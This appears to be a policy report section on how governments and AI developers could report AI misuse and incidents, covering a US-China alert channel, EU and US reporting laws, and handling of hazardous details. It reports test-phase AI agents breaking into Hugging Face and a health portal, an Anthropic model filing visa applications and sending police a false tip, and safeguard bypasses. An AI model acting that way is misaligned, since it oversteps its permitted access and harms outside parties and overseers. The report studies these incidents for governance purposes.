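The data would also be skewed. A system that learned only from public declarations would have had 39 of them in 2025. It would have scrutinised the countries that chose to be open and missed the 74 that did not. Rich countries publish more papers, patents and budgets than poor ones, so the system would flag them more often for the same conduct. A government with something to hide could plant false documents for the system to find. Few governments would accept a finding of suspicion from a model whose reasoning cannot be explained, particularly if a rival government or a single company ran it.

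The idea still has some merit. Scholars at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, see the speech as a chance to draw a reluctant US administration into work on the treaty. Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a one-year voluntary trial, based on public information, in which any flagged country would have the right to see the reasoning and answer in writing. The organisers would judge the trial by whether declarations became more complete and how many queries members resolved. It seems cheap enough to be worth doing. The word "verification" is a mistake, though, because it would suggest that a country with no flags had passed an inspection, when no inspection had taken place.

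### The UN directory of cyber contact points

None of these reports helps during an ongoing incident. Suppose a hospital in Marenia loses its patient records at midnight, and the intruder works so fast that the technicians suspect an AI agent. The traffic comes from servers in a country with which Marenia has few dealings. Marenia's duty officer needs the name of someone there who is available at that hour and can have the servers switched off.

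The United Nations opened a directory of national contacts for such reports and alerts in May 2024, after a working group of all its members agreed on the design. Each participating state can name a diplomatic contact, usually in the foreign ministry, and a technical contact, usually in the national computer emergency response team. The UN's disarmament office keeps the list and periodically sends test messages to see who replies. Participation is voluntary, and more than 100 states had joined by 2025.

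Marenia's officer would look up the other country's technical contact, describe the attack, give the addresses of the servers and ask for help. If nobody replied, the officer could try the diplomatic contact, who may be slower but can put pressure on other parts of the government. The directory does little more than list whom to call. It sets no threshold for a call and no deadline for a reply. UN members have agreed that a state should respond to appropriate requests from another whose critical infrastructure is under attack, but this norm is not binding. A contact can also acknowledge a message without accepting that it is true.

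The directory also has two gaps that matter for AI. It covers only cyber incidents, so it would not help police who found plans for a toxic gas on a laptop. Its technical contacts may also know how to trace servers but not whom to call at an AI company. Each state could add a contact who deals with AI developers, which would probably cost less than setting up a separate network.

### The channel between the United States and China

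The United States and China, which make the most powerful AI models, began discussing their own emergency line in 2023. In 2024, an American delegation went to Switzerland to talk about the dangers of runaway AI. Attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated the subject as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to US export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). That November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The idea of an emergency line then lapsed until the spring of 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

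On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Within a week both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where Beijing writes "AI". The quoted passages do not define an incident.

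Analysts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, differ on where the threshold might be. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the July break-in would have met Triolo's test as soon as the agents got in, but it might never have met Chan's, since the agents are not known to have shut anything down. An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health data portal might not meet Chan's test either.

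With a low threshold for reporting, officials at both ends would spend much of their time on trivial calls and might stop taking them seriously. With a high one, they would hear of an attack only after the damage, when the warning had lost most of its value. The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks suggest a way to avoid both problems. A government must notify the organisation within 24 hours if an outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it may spread abroad, or it may lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. A version for AI could use four questions that an official could answer at night, before anyone knew the cause: whether the agent or attacker is still active, whether it has crossed a border, whether it has reached a critical system, and whether others are vulnerable to the same method.

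Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, expects both accidents and deliberate attacks. The two would lead to very different calls. After an accident, the caller would want to reassure the other government that the agent's actions were not ordered, and to explain how to block it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government could convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way without such a call. After an attack, the caller may be accusing someone on the other side's territory. In 2025, Anthropic linked a hacking campaign that used Claude to the Chinese state. A call from Washington to Beijing about that campaign would have been an accusation, and Beijing would probably have denied it. The channel therefore looks better suited to accidents than to AI-enabled misuse, unless the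 attackers are a criminal or terrorist group that both governments want to stop.

### Who picks up, and what they would know

By mid-November, neither the US nor China had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The trade negotiators, Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, lead the wider AI dialogue as part of their economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This gives the dialogue access to powerful people, but it also exposes the channel to disputes over tariffs and chips, and neither man is suited to reviewing technical evidence such as server logs.

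Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the two countries' existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. Sisson adds that both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly important infrastructure. Somebody on duty would have to decide within minutes which calls need to reach the leaders. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, so military emergencies may have a separate route.

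An official who answers the line between the US and China will know only what companies have told their government. Bessent wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, but the US government cannot warn China about an OpenAI agent unless OpenAI has noticed the problem and reported it. If Hugging Face had been based in Shanghai, an American official taking a call during the four days before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own would have had no information to add. The official might in good faith have denied that any American company was involved, which could have done more harm than saying nothing.

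For this reason Triolo puts domestic rules first. Each government would require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then agree on which of those to pass on. The threshold for reports between governments cannot be lower than the threshold for company reports. If American companies had to report only incidents that injured someone, the United States could not promise to tell China about less serious ones. The European Union and California already impose some reporting duties on developers, but the channel requires duties that cover every major company in both countries. The Straits Times lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the main doubts about the American proposal.

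Even a channel that worked perfectly would connect only two governments. If an American agent disabled the hospital's computer systems in Marenia, Marenia's duty officer would again have to rely on the UN directory.

### The November talks

Before the next round of talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), which listed what the two sides still had to settle. The account called on them to define a major risk and a serious loss of control, and to decide which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share, and what to do about a side that failed to report. The last item would add some enforcement to a channel that so far has none. Bessent stated more general expectations, namely that the two sides would exchange good practice on testing advanced models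 before release and keep human judgement in command.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders thought "minimum guardrails" for AI were a good idea but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, and the United States had not yet issued its own account when NDTV published *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

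The most definite result concerned the armed forces. Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and it does not cover incident alerts. As far as either government has disclosed, the Shenzhen talks set no threshold, deadline or duty officer for the channel.

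Officials were to take up the details on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The US–China AI dialogue begins") in Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December. Expectations were low. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, had said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. Sam Bresnick, who studies emerging technology at Georgetown University, thought the realistic aim for now was to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

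## Reports by AI developers

Developers usually see AI-enabled misuse before any government does, because the conversations take place on their computers. In the laptop case, the chatbot's developer could have noticed the questions about toxic gas weeks before the police found them. A warning would have helped only if it reached someone who could act on it in time. The right recipient depends on what the developer has found.

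### What a developer could report

The most urgent reports concern users who seem to be preparing an attack. Only the authorities in the user's country can search the user's premises, so they need the report within hours if the user already has materials, and within days if the user is still asking general questions. The developer may not know which country the user is in, since it often has only an IP address, which people can disguise.

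Companies normally ban users who misuse their models, which protects their own product but leaves the user free to try another. If they shared a list of banned accounts, other developers could check the same day for matching email addresses, payment cards or patterns of questions. A ban can also hinder the police by warning the suspect, so in a serious case a company should probably call them before it closes the account.

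Sometimes a user finds a way to make a model answer questions it should refuse. The same trick often works on several companies' models, so rival developers are the people to tell, and they can start checking their own models within hours. A government can do little with such a report except restrict the model, as the United States did in June 2026. After concern about a reported bypass, it directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

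Late reporting does the most harm when a model is stolen, because nobody can recall the model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, once a thief has copied them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that anyone who holds the weights can retrain a model to drop its safeguards at little cost. In the first hours, cloud companies and cyber agencies may still be able to block or trace the transfer. After that, the report matters most to DNA suppliers and those who defend hospitals and power grids, because they have to assume that attackers may have the model without its safeguards.

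Test results can give the longest warning. If a company finds a month before release that a new model can break into widely used software, the software's makers can spend that month fixing the flaws. In chemistry and biology there is less to fix, and a health ministry cannot stockpile a new antidote in a month, though it could tell laboratories and suppliers what to watch for. The ministry may get no warning at all about chemical risks. Sofi points out that companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but typically say little about chemical attacks.

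California's reporting form requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Police would also need to know where the user probably was, how far the plan had got, whether the user had mentioned materials or a target, and how sure the company was that any of it was serious.

### The rules and their thresholds

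Two laws now in force require developers to report incidents, one in the European Union and one in California. A third, in New York, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government has a voluntary process, which concerns new models more than incidents.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights rules; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code adds serious security breaches, including theft of a model | Under the code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
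| California SB 53 | Theft of a model, tampering or loss of control that kills or injures someone; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
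| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents; some key definitions match California's | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Executive Order 14409 | None for incidents; companies may offer the government models with advanced cyber abilities | Up to 30 days' access before trusted partners receive the model | Federal agencies; the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify | None |

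The EU reporting duty covers only the most capable general-purpose models. The Act requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadlines. Those are in the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. A company that refuses to sign the code still has to report, but it can dispute how soon it must do so.

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalties, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). New York's deadline is much shorter (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The New York penalties in the table come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, which describes the act before its final amendment. New York's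 new office may also accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and SB 53 gives California a similar option.

These thresholds suit disasters better than attempted misuse. If thieves copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was hurt, the European code would give the company five days to report the theft. California would not require a report, because theft counts there only if it causes death or bodily injury.

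The chatbot company in the laptop case would not have to report under either law. The EU definition requires that harm has already happened. California defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and the duty to report begins when that risk turns into harm. The 24-hour rule applies only to something that already qualifies as a critical safety incident, so it would not cover a planned gas attack. Both laws therefore leave out foiled plots, which a reporting body would most like to learn from.

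### The voluntary federal process

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), in June 2026. Under the order, the NSA's director uses secret tests to decide whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government early access. A model that was very good at designing toxins but poor at hacking would not qualify, so the process does little about chemical and biological attacks.

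The order also does not mention a national "reporting and disclosure standard", which the administration had listed among its priorities about six months earlier, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. Another weakness is that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that independent, federally funded research centres assess the models instead, while the agencies keep the final decision.

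It is disputed how voluntary the process is. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had not published its framework for carrying out the order or made clear whether companies could share covered models with foreign governments. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner wrote for the Center for American Progress, argues that the programme is voluntary in name only. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but this sequence of events is hard to explain if companies felt free to refuse. However, fear of the US government would not make companies report to anyone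 else.

In late September the White House also signed an accord, again voluntary, with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But ten days later its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and called this "not optional". The task force was responding to two incidents involving Anthropic. The company had told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, and an Anthropic model had also sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that the statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to disclose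 an incident.

Reporting deadlines also do not prevent delays in discovering an incident. The model submitted one visa application in May and the rest in August, but Anthropic discovered the incidents only in late September and contacted the department on 8 October. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a company that monitors its models badly can meet it even when reporting an incident months after it happened.

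### Whether internal tests count

The Hugging Face break-in, the visit to Australia's health data portal and Anthropic's breaches of outside systems all began in tests, before the models reached customers. It is unclear whether developers must report such events.

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market. A company whose experimental model escapes from a test can therefore argue that it does not have to report the escape. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, long before release. The Act's wording seems to support the companies' argument, because its definition of real-world testing describes a planned trial, not an escape. If the companies are right, the Act does not cover the incidents that most alarmed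 governments in 2026.

California's law covers some internal use. The largest developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months. But the law's definition of an incident is hard to apply to a case like Hugging Face, where nobody was hurt. The state would have to rely on the clause about deception, which excludes deception in a test meant to elicit it. OpenAI meant its test to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exclusion might not apply. The state would also have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, and that this materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

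California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November 2026. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, which fall under general laws unrelated to reporting.

None of these rules requires developers to inform the OPCW, the BWC's support unit or the 1540 Committee. SB 53 allows California to pass incident reports to the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments or international bodies. A report about a nerve agent would reach the OPCW only if the US government chose to send it.

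### Sharing without a legal duty

Developers already share some of what they find with one another. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models and ways around their safeguards, threats from attackers, and new capabilities that might endanger the public. Sharing between developers suits reports of banned accounts and safeguard failures, because other developers are the ones who can act on them. No Chinese company signed, and outsiders cannot easily judge how much the members exchange.

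Some companies also publish reports on misuse. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed the hacking campaign that it linked to the Chinese state. It investigated for about ten days, banning accounts and informing victims and the authorities as it went, and published a report in November. The report came too late to help the first victims, though it showed other companies what to look for. But companies choose which cases to publish, so nobody can use these reports to work out how common misuse is or which company has the most.

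The OECD published a common format for AI incident reports in February 2025, with 29 criteria for describing what happened. If developers used it and added the suspected intent, a body could at least compare reports from different countries.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and colleagues, proposes a more ambitious system for reporting dangerous capabilities to governments, adapted from the way security researchers report software flaws. Anyone who finds that a model can do something dangerous would tell a central coordinator, which would pass important reports to the agencies and companies that can analyse the danger and respond to it. The system is designed for the United States and allows for both voluntary and compulsory reports. Its main benefit is that a developer needs only one contact, because the coordinator works out whether a finding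 matters to a hospital, a software company or the army.

Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues that a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before anyone uses it to commit an offence. His proposal of November 2026, summarised by Biometric Update, would require the developer to notify a regulator in confidence, assess and reduce the risk, and give different users different levels of access. The extra duties would apply only to models with serious cyber abilities that attackers could foreseeably use against exposed systems, which should spare small companies. The proposal would cover the period before the first attack, which incident rules do not, but only for cyber misuse.

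In both designs, the final recipient of a report is a national authority. In September 2026, twenty-two leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia but not those of the United States or China, signed a call for governments to share reports of serious incidents with one another.

### How many reports would be real

An international body would have to decide how suspicious a conversation must be before developers should report it. The following example uses invented figures, but the arithmetic would be the same with real ones.

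Suppose one developer's models handle 500 million conversations a day, and one in ten million is part of a real attempt to prepare a chemical, biological or cyber attack. An automatic detector that catches 90% of these would flag 45 of the 50 real cases each day. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent conversations, it would produce about 500,000 false alarms a day. If the company forwarded every flag, only about one in 11,000 of the reports the reporting body received would be real.

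The share of reports that are real is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of conversations that belong to attackers, d is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of innocent conversations that it flags by mistake. When p is tiny, f matters far more than d. Catching every attacker's conversation (d = 1) would add five real reports a day to the 45 but would not reduce the 500,000 false ones.

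At half an hour each, reading one day's flagged conversations would occupy more than 31,000 people for eight hours. Suppose that a second program looks at each flagged user's whole history before any person does, and that it discards 99% of the innocent cases but also a fifth of the real ones. About 315 reviewers could read the remaining cases. Suppose also that they recognise three-quarters of the real cases and wrongly pass on one innocent case in 200.

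| Stage | Real | Innocent | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations in a day | 50 | About 500 million | 1 in 10 million |
| After the detector | 45 | 500,000 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| After the second program | 36 | 5,000 | About 1 in 140 |
| After human review | 27 | 25 | About 1 in 2 |

The body would now receive 52 reports a day, about half of them real, so an analyst would take them seriously. But 23 of the 50 real cases each day would never reach it. The body would also still receive about 19,000 reports a year from a single company, or more than 3,000 for each of the 1540 Committee's six experts if they had to handle them.

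The result depends heavily on how rare attackers are, which nobody knows. If they were ten times rarer, the same process would produce about 28 reports a day, and only one in ten would concern a real attacker. The example also assumes, generously, that the stages make independent mistakes. If the detector wrongly flags a toxicologist's questions, the second program probably will too, and perhaps the reviewers. But a real attacker will probably have more than one conversation, which gives the company several chances to notice.

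The company should do this sorting itself, so that it does not send the body the conversations of hundreds of thousands of innocent people a day. The body could help more by agreeing with developers on what reviewers should look for, and by telling them afterwards which reports proved correct, since reviewers would not otherwise learn how often they were wrong.

### Why a company would report, or keep quiet

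AI companies have a common interest in catching attackers. A user banned by Anthropic can open an account with Google the same day, and a massacre planned with one company's chatbot would lead to regulation of all of them. Warning a rival takes little effort, and the rival may return the favor. Companies probably also publish threat reports partly for commercial reasons, because the reports make them look vigilant and advertise the power of their models.

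The law can encourage developers to report as well as discourage them. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). If the province wins, developers will see more legal risk in not reporting. They may then report far too much, since a company that fears being sued over one missed case has a strong reason to forward the other 500,000.

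OpenAI's experience in California suggests the opposite lesson. The company published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face break-in and called it a warning shot. Four months after the break-in, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had been transparent and was being singled out for a problem that every major laboratory had found. The state may well be right about OpenAI's safety practices, but lawyers at other companies will have noticed that an honest account of a failure can be used as evidence against the company that wrote it.

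A legislature could change this by protecting companies that report. SB 53 offers a little protection by exempting incident reports from California's public records law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes much more. Developers certified by private bodies, under government oversight, would be protected from civil lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A legislature could offer similar protection in return for prompt reports, but some victims would lose their chance of compensation. The protection should therefore probably cover the report itself and not the carelessness it reveals. An international body could not offer even this limited protection, because only national law can stop a lawsuit.

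Commercial rivalry also discourages developers from reporting. Competitors can learn where a model is weak from a report of a safeguard failure, and what is possible from a report of a new capability. Such reports may also alarm a government. After the 18-day shutdown in June, a company that discovers a bypass has to consider that it might lose weeks of revenue if it tells the US government, while a competitor that stays silent about the same flaw keeps its customers.

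Users also have reasons to object. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and a false report could lead police to investigate an innocent person. The danger is greater when reports cross borders, because a government could call a dissident a hacker and request the conversations. If users came to expect that chatbot companies would report them, the careful ones would move to open-weight models on their own machines, and attackers would presumably be among the first to do so.

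These incentives favour reports about outsiders, because a company benefits from describing a criminal it caught but is harmed by disclosing that it failed to protect its model weights. Voluntary reporting should therefore work tolerably for banned accounts and attempted misuse, but badly for stolen models and internal failures, where a legal duty to report matters most.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

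A company can withdraw its own safety commitments, as Anthropic did when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not demonstrate adequate safety measures before a model crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. Sofi recounts that version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced that commitment with public goals that the company calls non-binding.

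Anthropic said that stopping on its own would not make the world safer if competitors carried on. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said the company did not feel that "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" in those conditions. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, replied that a company with this view should be pushing for stronger regulation, and that Anthropic was doing less of this than its own reasoning implied it should.

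Voluntary commitments may still have some value. The revision in which Anthropic dropped its promise to pause also added regular risk reports, outside expert review in high-risk cases and protections for whistleblowers. Anthropic gave up the promise that could have lost it its place in the market, and made others that mainly require staff time. This is one revision by one company, and Sofi describes it to argue for compulsory rules. But it suggests that a promise to report may survive competition better than a promise to pause, provided that reporting remains a small burden. Reporting a flaw that might get a model switched off for 18 days is a larger burden, and a company could drop that promise as Anthropic dropped the pause, by publishing a new version of its policy.

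## Protecting sensitive information in reports

A developer willing to report must decide how much detail to include. A report detailed enough for a chemist to judge whether a plan would work may also be detailed enough for someone else to carry it out. In 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the risk of harm from sharing true information an information hazard. Even without instructions, an attacker can save months by learning that something is possible, or which of ten approaches experts take seriously.

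A full report on the laptop case would contain the chatbot's advice on making the gas, which is an information hazard, and the user's name, which is personal data. It might also contain the rules that the company's filter used to flag the conversations, which are a trade secret. If an intercepted phone call had led the police to the workshop, the interception would be a state secret.

The sensitive details in a report need different kinds of protection. The reporting body can replace the name with a case number, since only the local police need to know who the person is. A contract protects the filter's rules fairly well, because the company could sue a competitor that stole them. The government that intercepted the call will decide who hears about it, and will usually send a version that hides the source. These measures don't help much with the advice on making poison gas, because someone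 planning an attack would ignore a contract and a lawsuit can't make people forget what they have read, so it is safest to send that advice to as few people as possible.

If the body used a single "confidential" label, a company could hide an embarrassing failure by claiming it was too dangerous to share. Senders should therefore have to state what harm they fear from disclosing each part they withhold.

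### What each safeguard costs

The simplest safeguard is to leave out the dangerous detail, but the recipient then has to trust the sender about what was omitted. Readers can also sometimes work out what is missing. In November 2026 Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed on an unpublished Anthropic paper, posted a hash of its title. A hash is a string of characters computed from a text, and it is very hard to recover the text from it. But Hoskinson had not mixed in any random characters, so anyone could guess a title and check whether its hash matched. Someone had found the title by the next morning, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. This did little harm because Anthropic published the paper that evening, but a hashed short description of a dangerous experiment might be just as easy to guess.

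Tiered access gives different readers different versions of a report, which requires writing each version and vetting the people who see the most detailed one. Vetting is especially hard for an international body, which cannot run its own background checks and has to rely on what governments say about their own officials.

A sender can also share a conclusion without the method, and in cryptography the recipient can sometimes check it. If a company claims that it can forge a type of digital signature, the recipient can send it a new message and check whether it returns a valid forged signature. This works only for attacks that are practical to run. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that subtler results, which only speed up an attack, are harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm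 that it proves the right statement.

A zero-knowledge proof would let the company keep even the proof secret, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing why. The computer scientist Yael Kalai explains in HLF Foundation's *Cryptography* that researchers can convert any proof into this form, given a standard assumption about codes. Biology has no equivalent, because a claim that a model helped people finish a laboratory task rests on an experiment, and a reader who does not know the task cannot judge whether the experiment was a good test.

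Delaying the release of a report is useful when the information in it will soon become less dangerous. A description of a software flaw is of little use against hospitals once they have installed the update that fixes it. But a method of making a pathogen more dangerous may stay useful for decades, so a three-month delay achieves little. Delay also leaves people who did not receive the report early exposed while they wait.

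Reviewers can examine the material on the sender's premises and take away only their conclusions. This prevents copies from spreading, but it is slow and expensive, and the sender chooses what reviewers see.

### The OPCW's confidentiality rules

The OPCW combines several of these safeguards. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality, and the organisation sorts sensitive material into three levels: restricted, protected and highly protected. The state that supplies the information proposes the level. Staff see only what they need for their work, and they sign secrecy agreements that bind them until five years after they leave. If staff leak information, the Director-General can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. A separate commission handles disputes between the OPCW and its members over leaks.

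Plans and photographs that inspectors need for only one plant can stay locked up there instead of going to The Hague. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment, switch off computers and restrict sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the treaty, or traces of them. This lets an inspector find that a sample contains no nerve agent without learning what the plant makes.

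The rules have not kept everything secret. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four military intelligence officers from Russia, an OPCW member, after they parked a car full of hacking equipment beside the OPCW's headquarters. The following year an internal engineering assessment of an attack in Douma, Syria, appeared online. An OPCW inquiry later concluded that two former inspectors had broken the confidentiality rules.

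The rules are also better suited to trade secrets than to information hazards. The OPCW routinely shares each member's declarations with the others so that they can judge whether it is complying. Sharing a list of chemical plants this way is reasonable, but it would be reckless to do the same with a test showing how a model helped someone solve a problem with a pathogen.

### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

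Software researchers share dangerous information through a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, and the two agree on a publication date. The maker releases a fix, and then the two of them publish a description of the flaw. If many products share the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact all the makers at once.

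The deadline puts pressure on makers that would otherwise leave the flaw unfixed. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies, normally allows 90 days for a fix. If the maker meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the fix. But attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, which can help them locate the flaw. Users who update late may therefore be in more danger after a fix is released than before, and many of them are probably in countries with few technicians.

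AI has greatly increased the number of flaws that need this treatment. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find and repair flaws in important software. It found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. The project grew to about 200 organisations, including NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency. International organisations can evidently take part in this work.

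There is less reason to delay publishing a flaw when nobody uses the affected product yet. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. HAWK's developers withdrew it from a US standards competition the day after publication.

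The usual procedure for disclosing software flaws depends on somebody being able to fix them, which is seldom possible in biology. A reporting body could therefore copy most of that procedure for cyber reports, but it should not assume that everything in a biological report will eventually be published.

### One biological report, three readers

Suppose a developer asks 40 trained biologists to do a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one, and only half of them use its new model. The model helps, and the developer reports the result to an international body. The body could divide the report as follows.

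| | Public reader | National contact point | Small cleared group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A recent commercial model | Its name, and whether anyone can download it | The exact version and safeguard settings |
| Task | Laboratory work relevant to biological security | Practical troubleshooting, not planning | The full task and why it is a good substitute |
| Result | The model helped trained people; the test did not include beginners | 14 of 20 finished with the model, 7 of 20 without | Each person's result, without names, and where the model helped |
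| Reliability | One small test | A second laboratory will repeat it by March | The scoring method and reviewers' objections |
| What to do | Laboratories should follow existing rules on access and orders | Ask DNA suppliers to check new customers; whom to call | Decide whether the developer's new safeguards work |

The contact point in Marenia, the invented country with one pathogen laboratory, could act on its version of the report without knowing the task. It would need to know whether the model was open-weight, because new safeguards cannot protect copies already downloaded. Only the members of the cleared group would see the model's answers, which they would read at the developer's office without taking copies.

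Leaving the model's name out of the public version is debatable. Omitting it avoids drawing attackers to the model, but they would probably try the leading models anyway, and developers often publish similar results themselves. The body should withhold the name only if it is not already public.

Marenia would also have to trust a dozen strangers who had seen more than it had. It would have more reason to trust them if some came from countries without large AI companies. The body could review the restrictions every six months, since classified information tends to stay secret by default.

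### The cryptography disclosures of 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings, and they did not disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They advised everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should resist quantum computers and do not share these weaknesses.

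Much of the news was public by then. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that on 2 December three US agencies had said AI companies' discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move immediately. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still move quickly.

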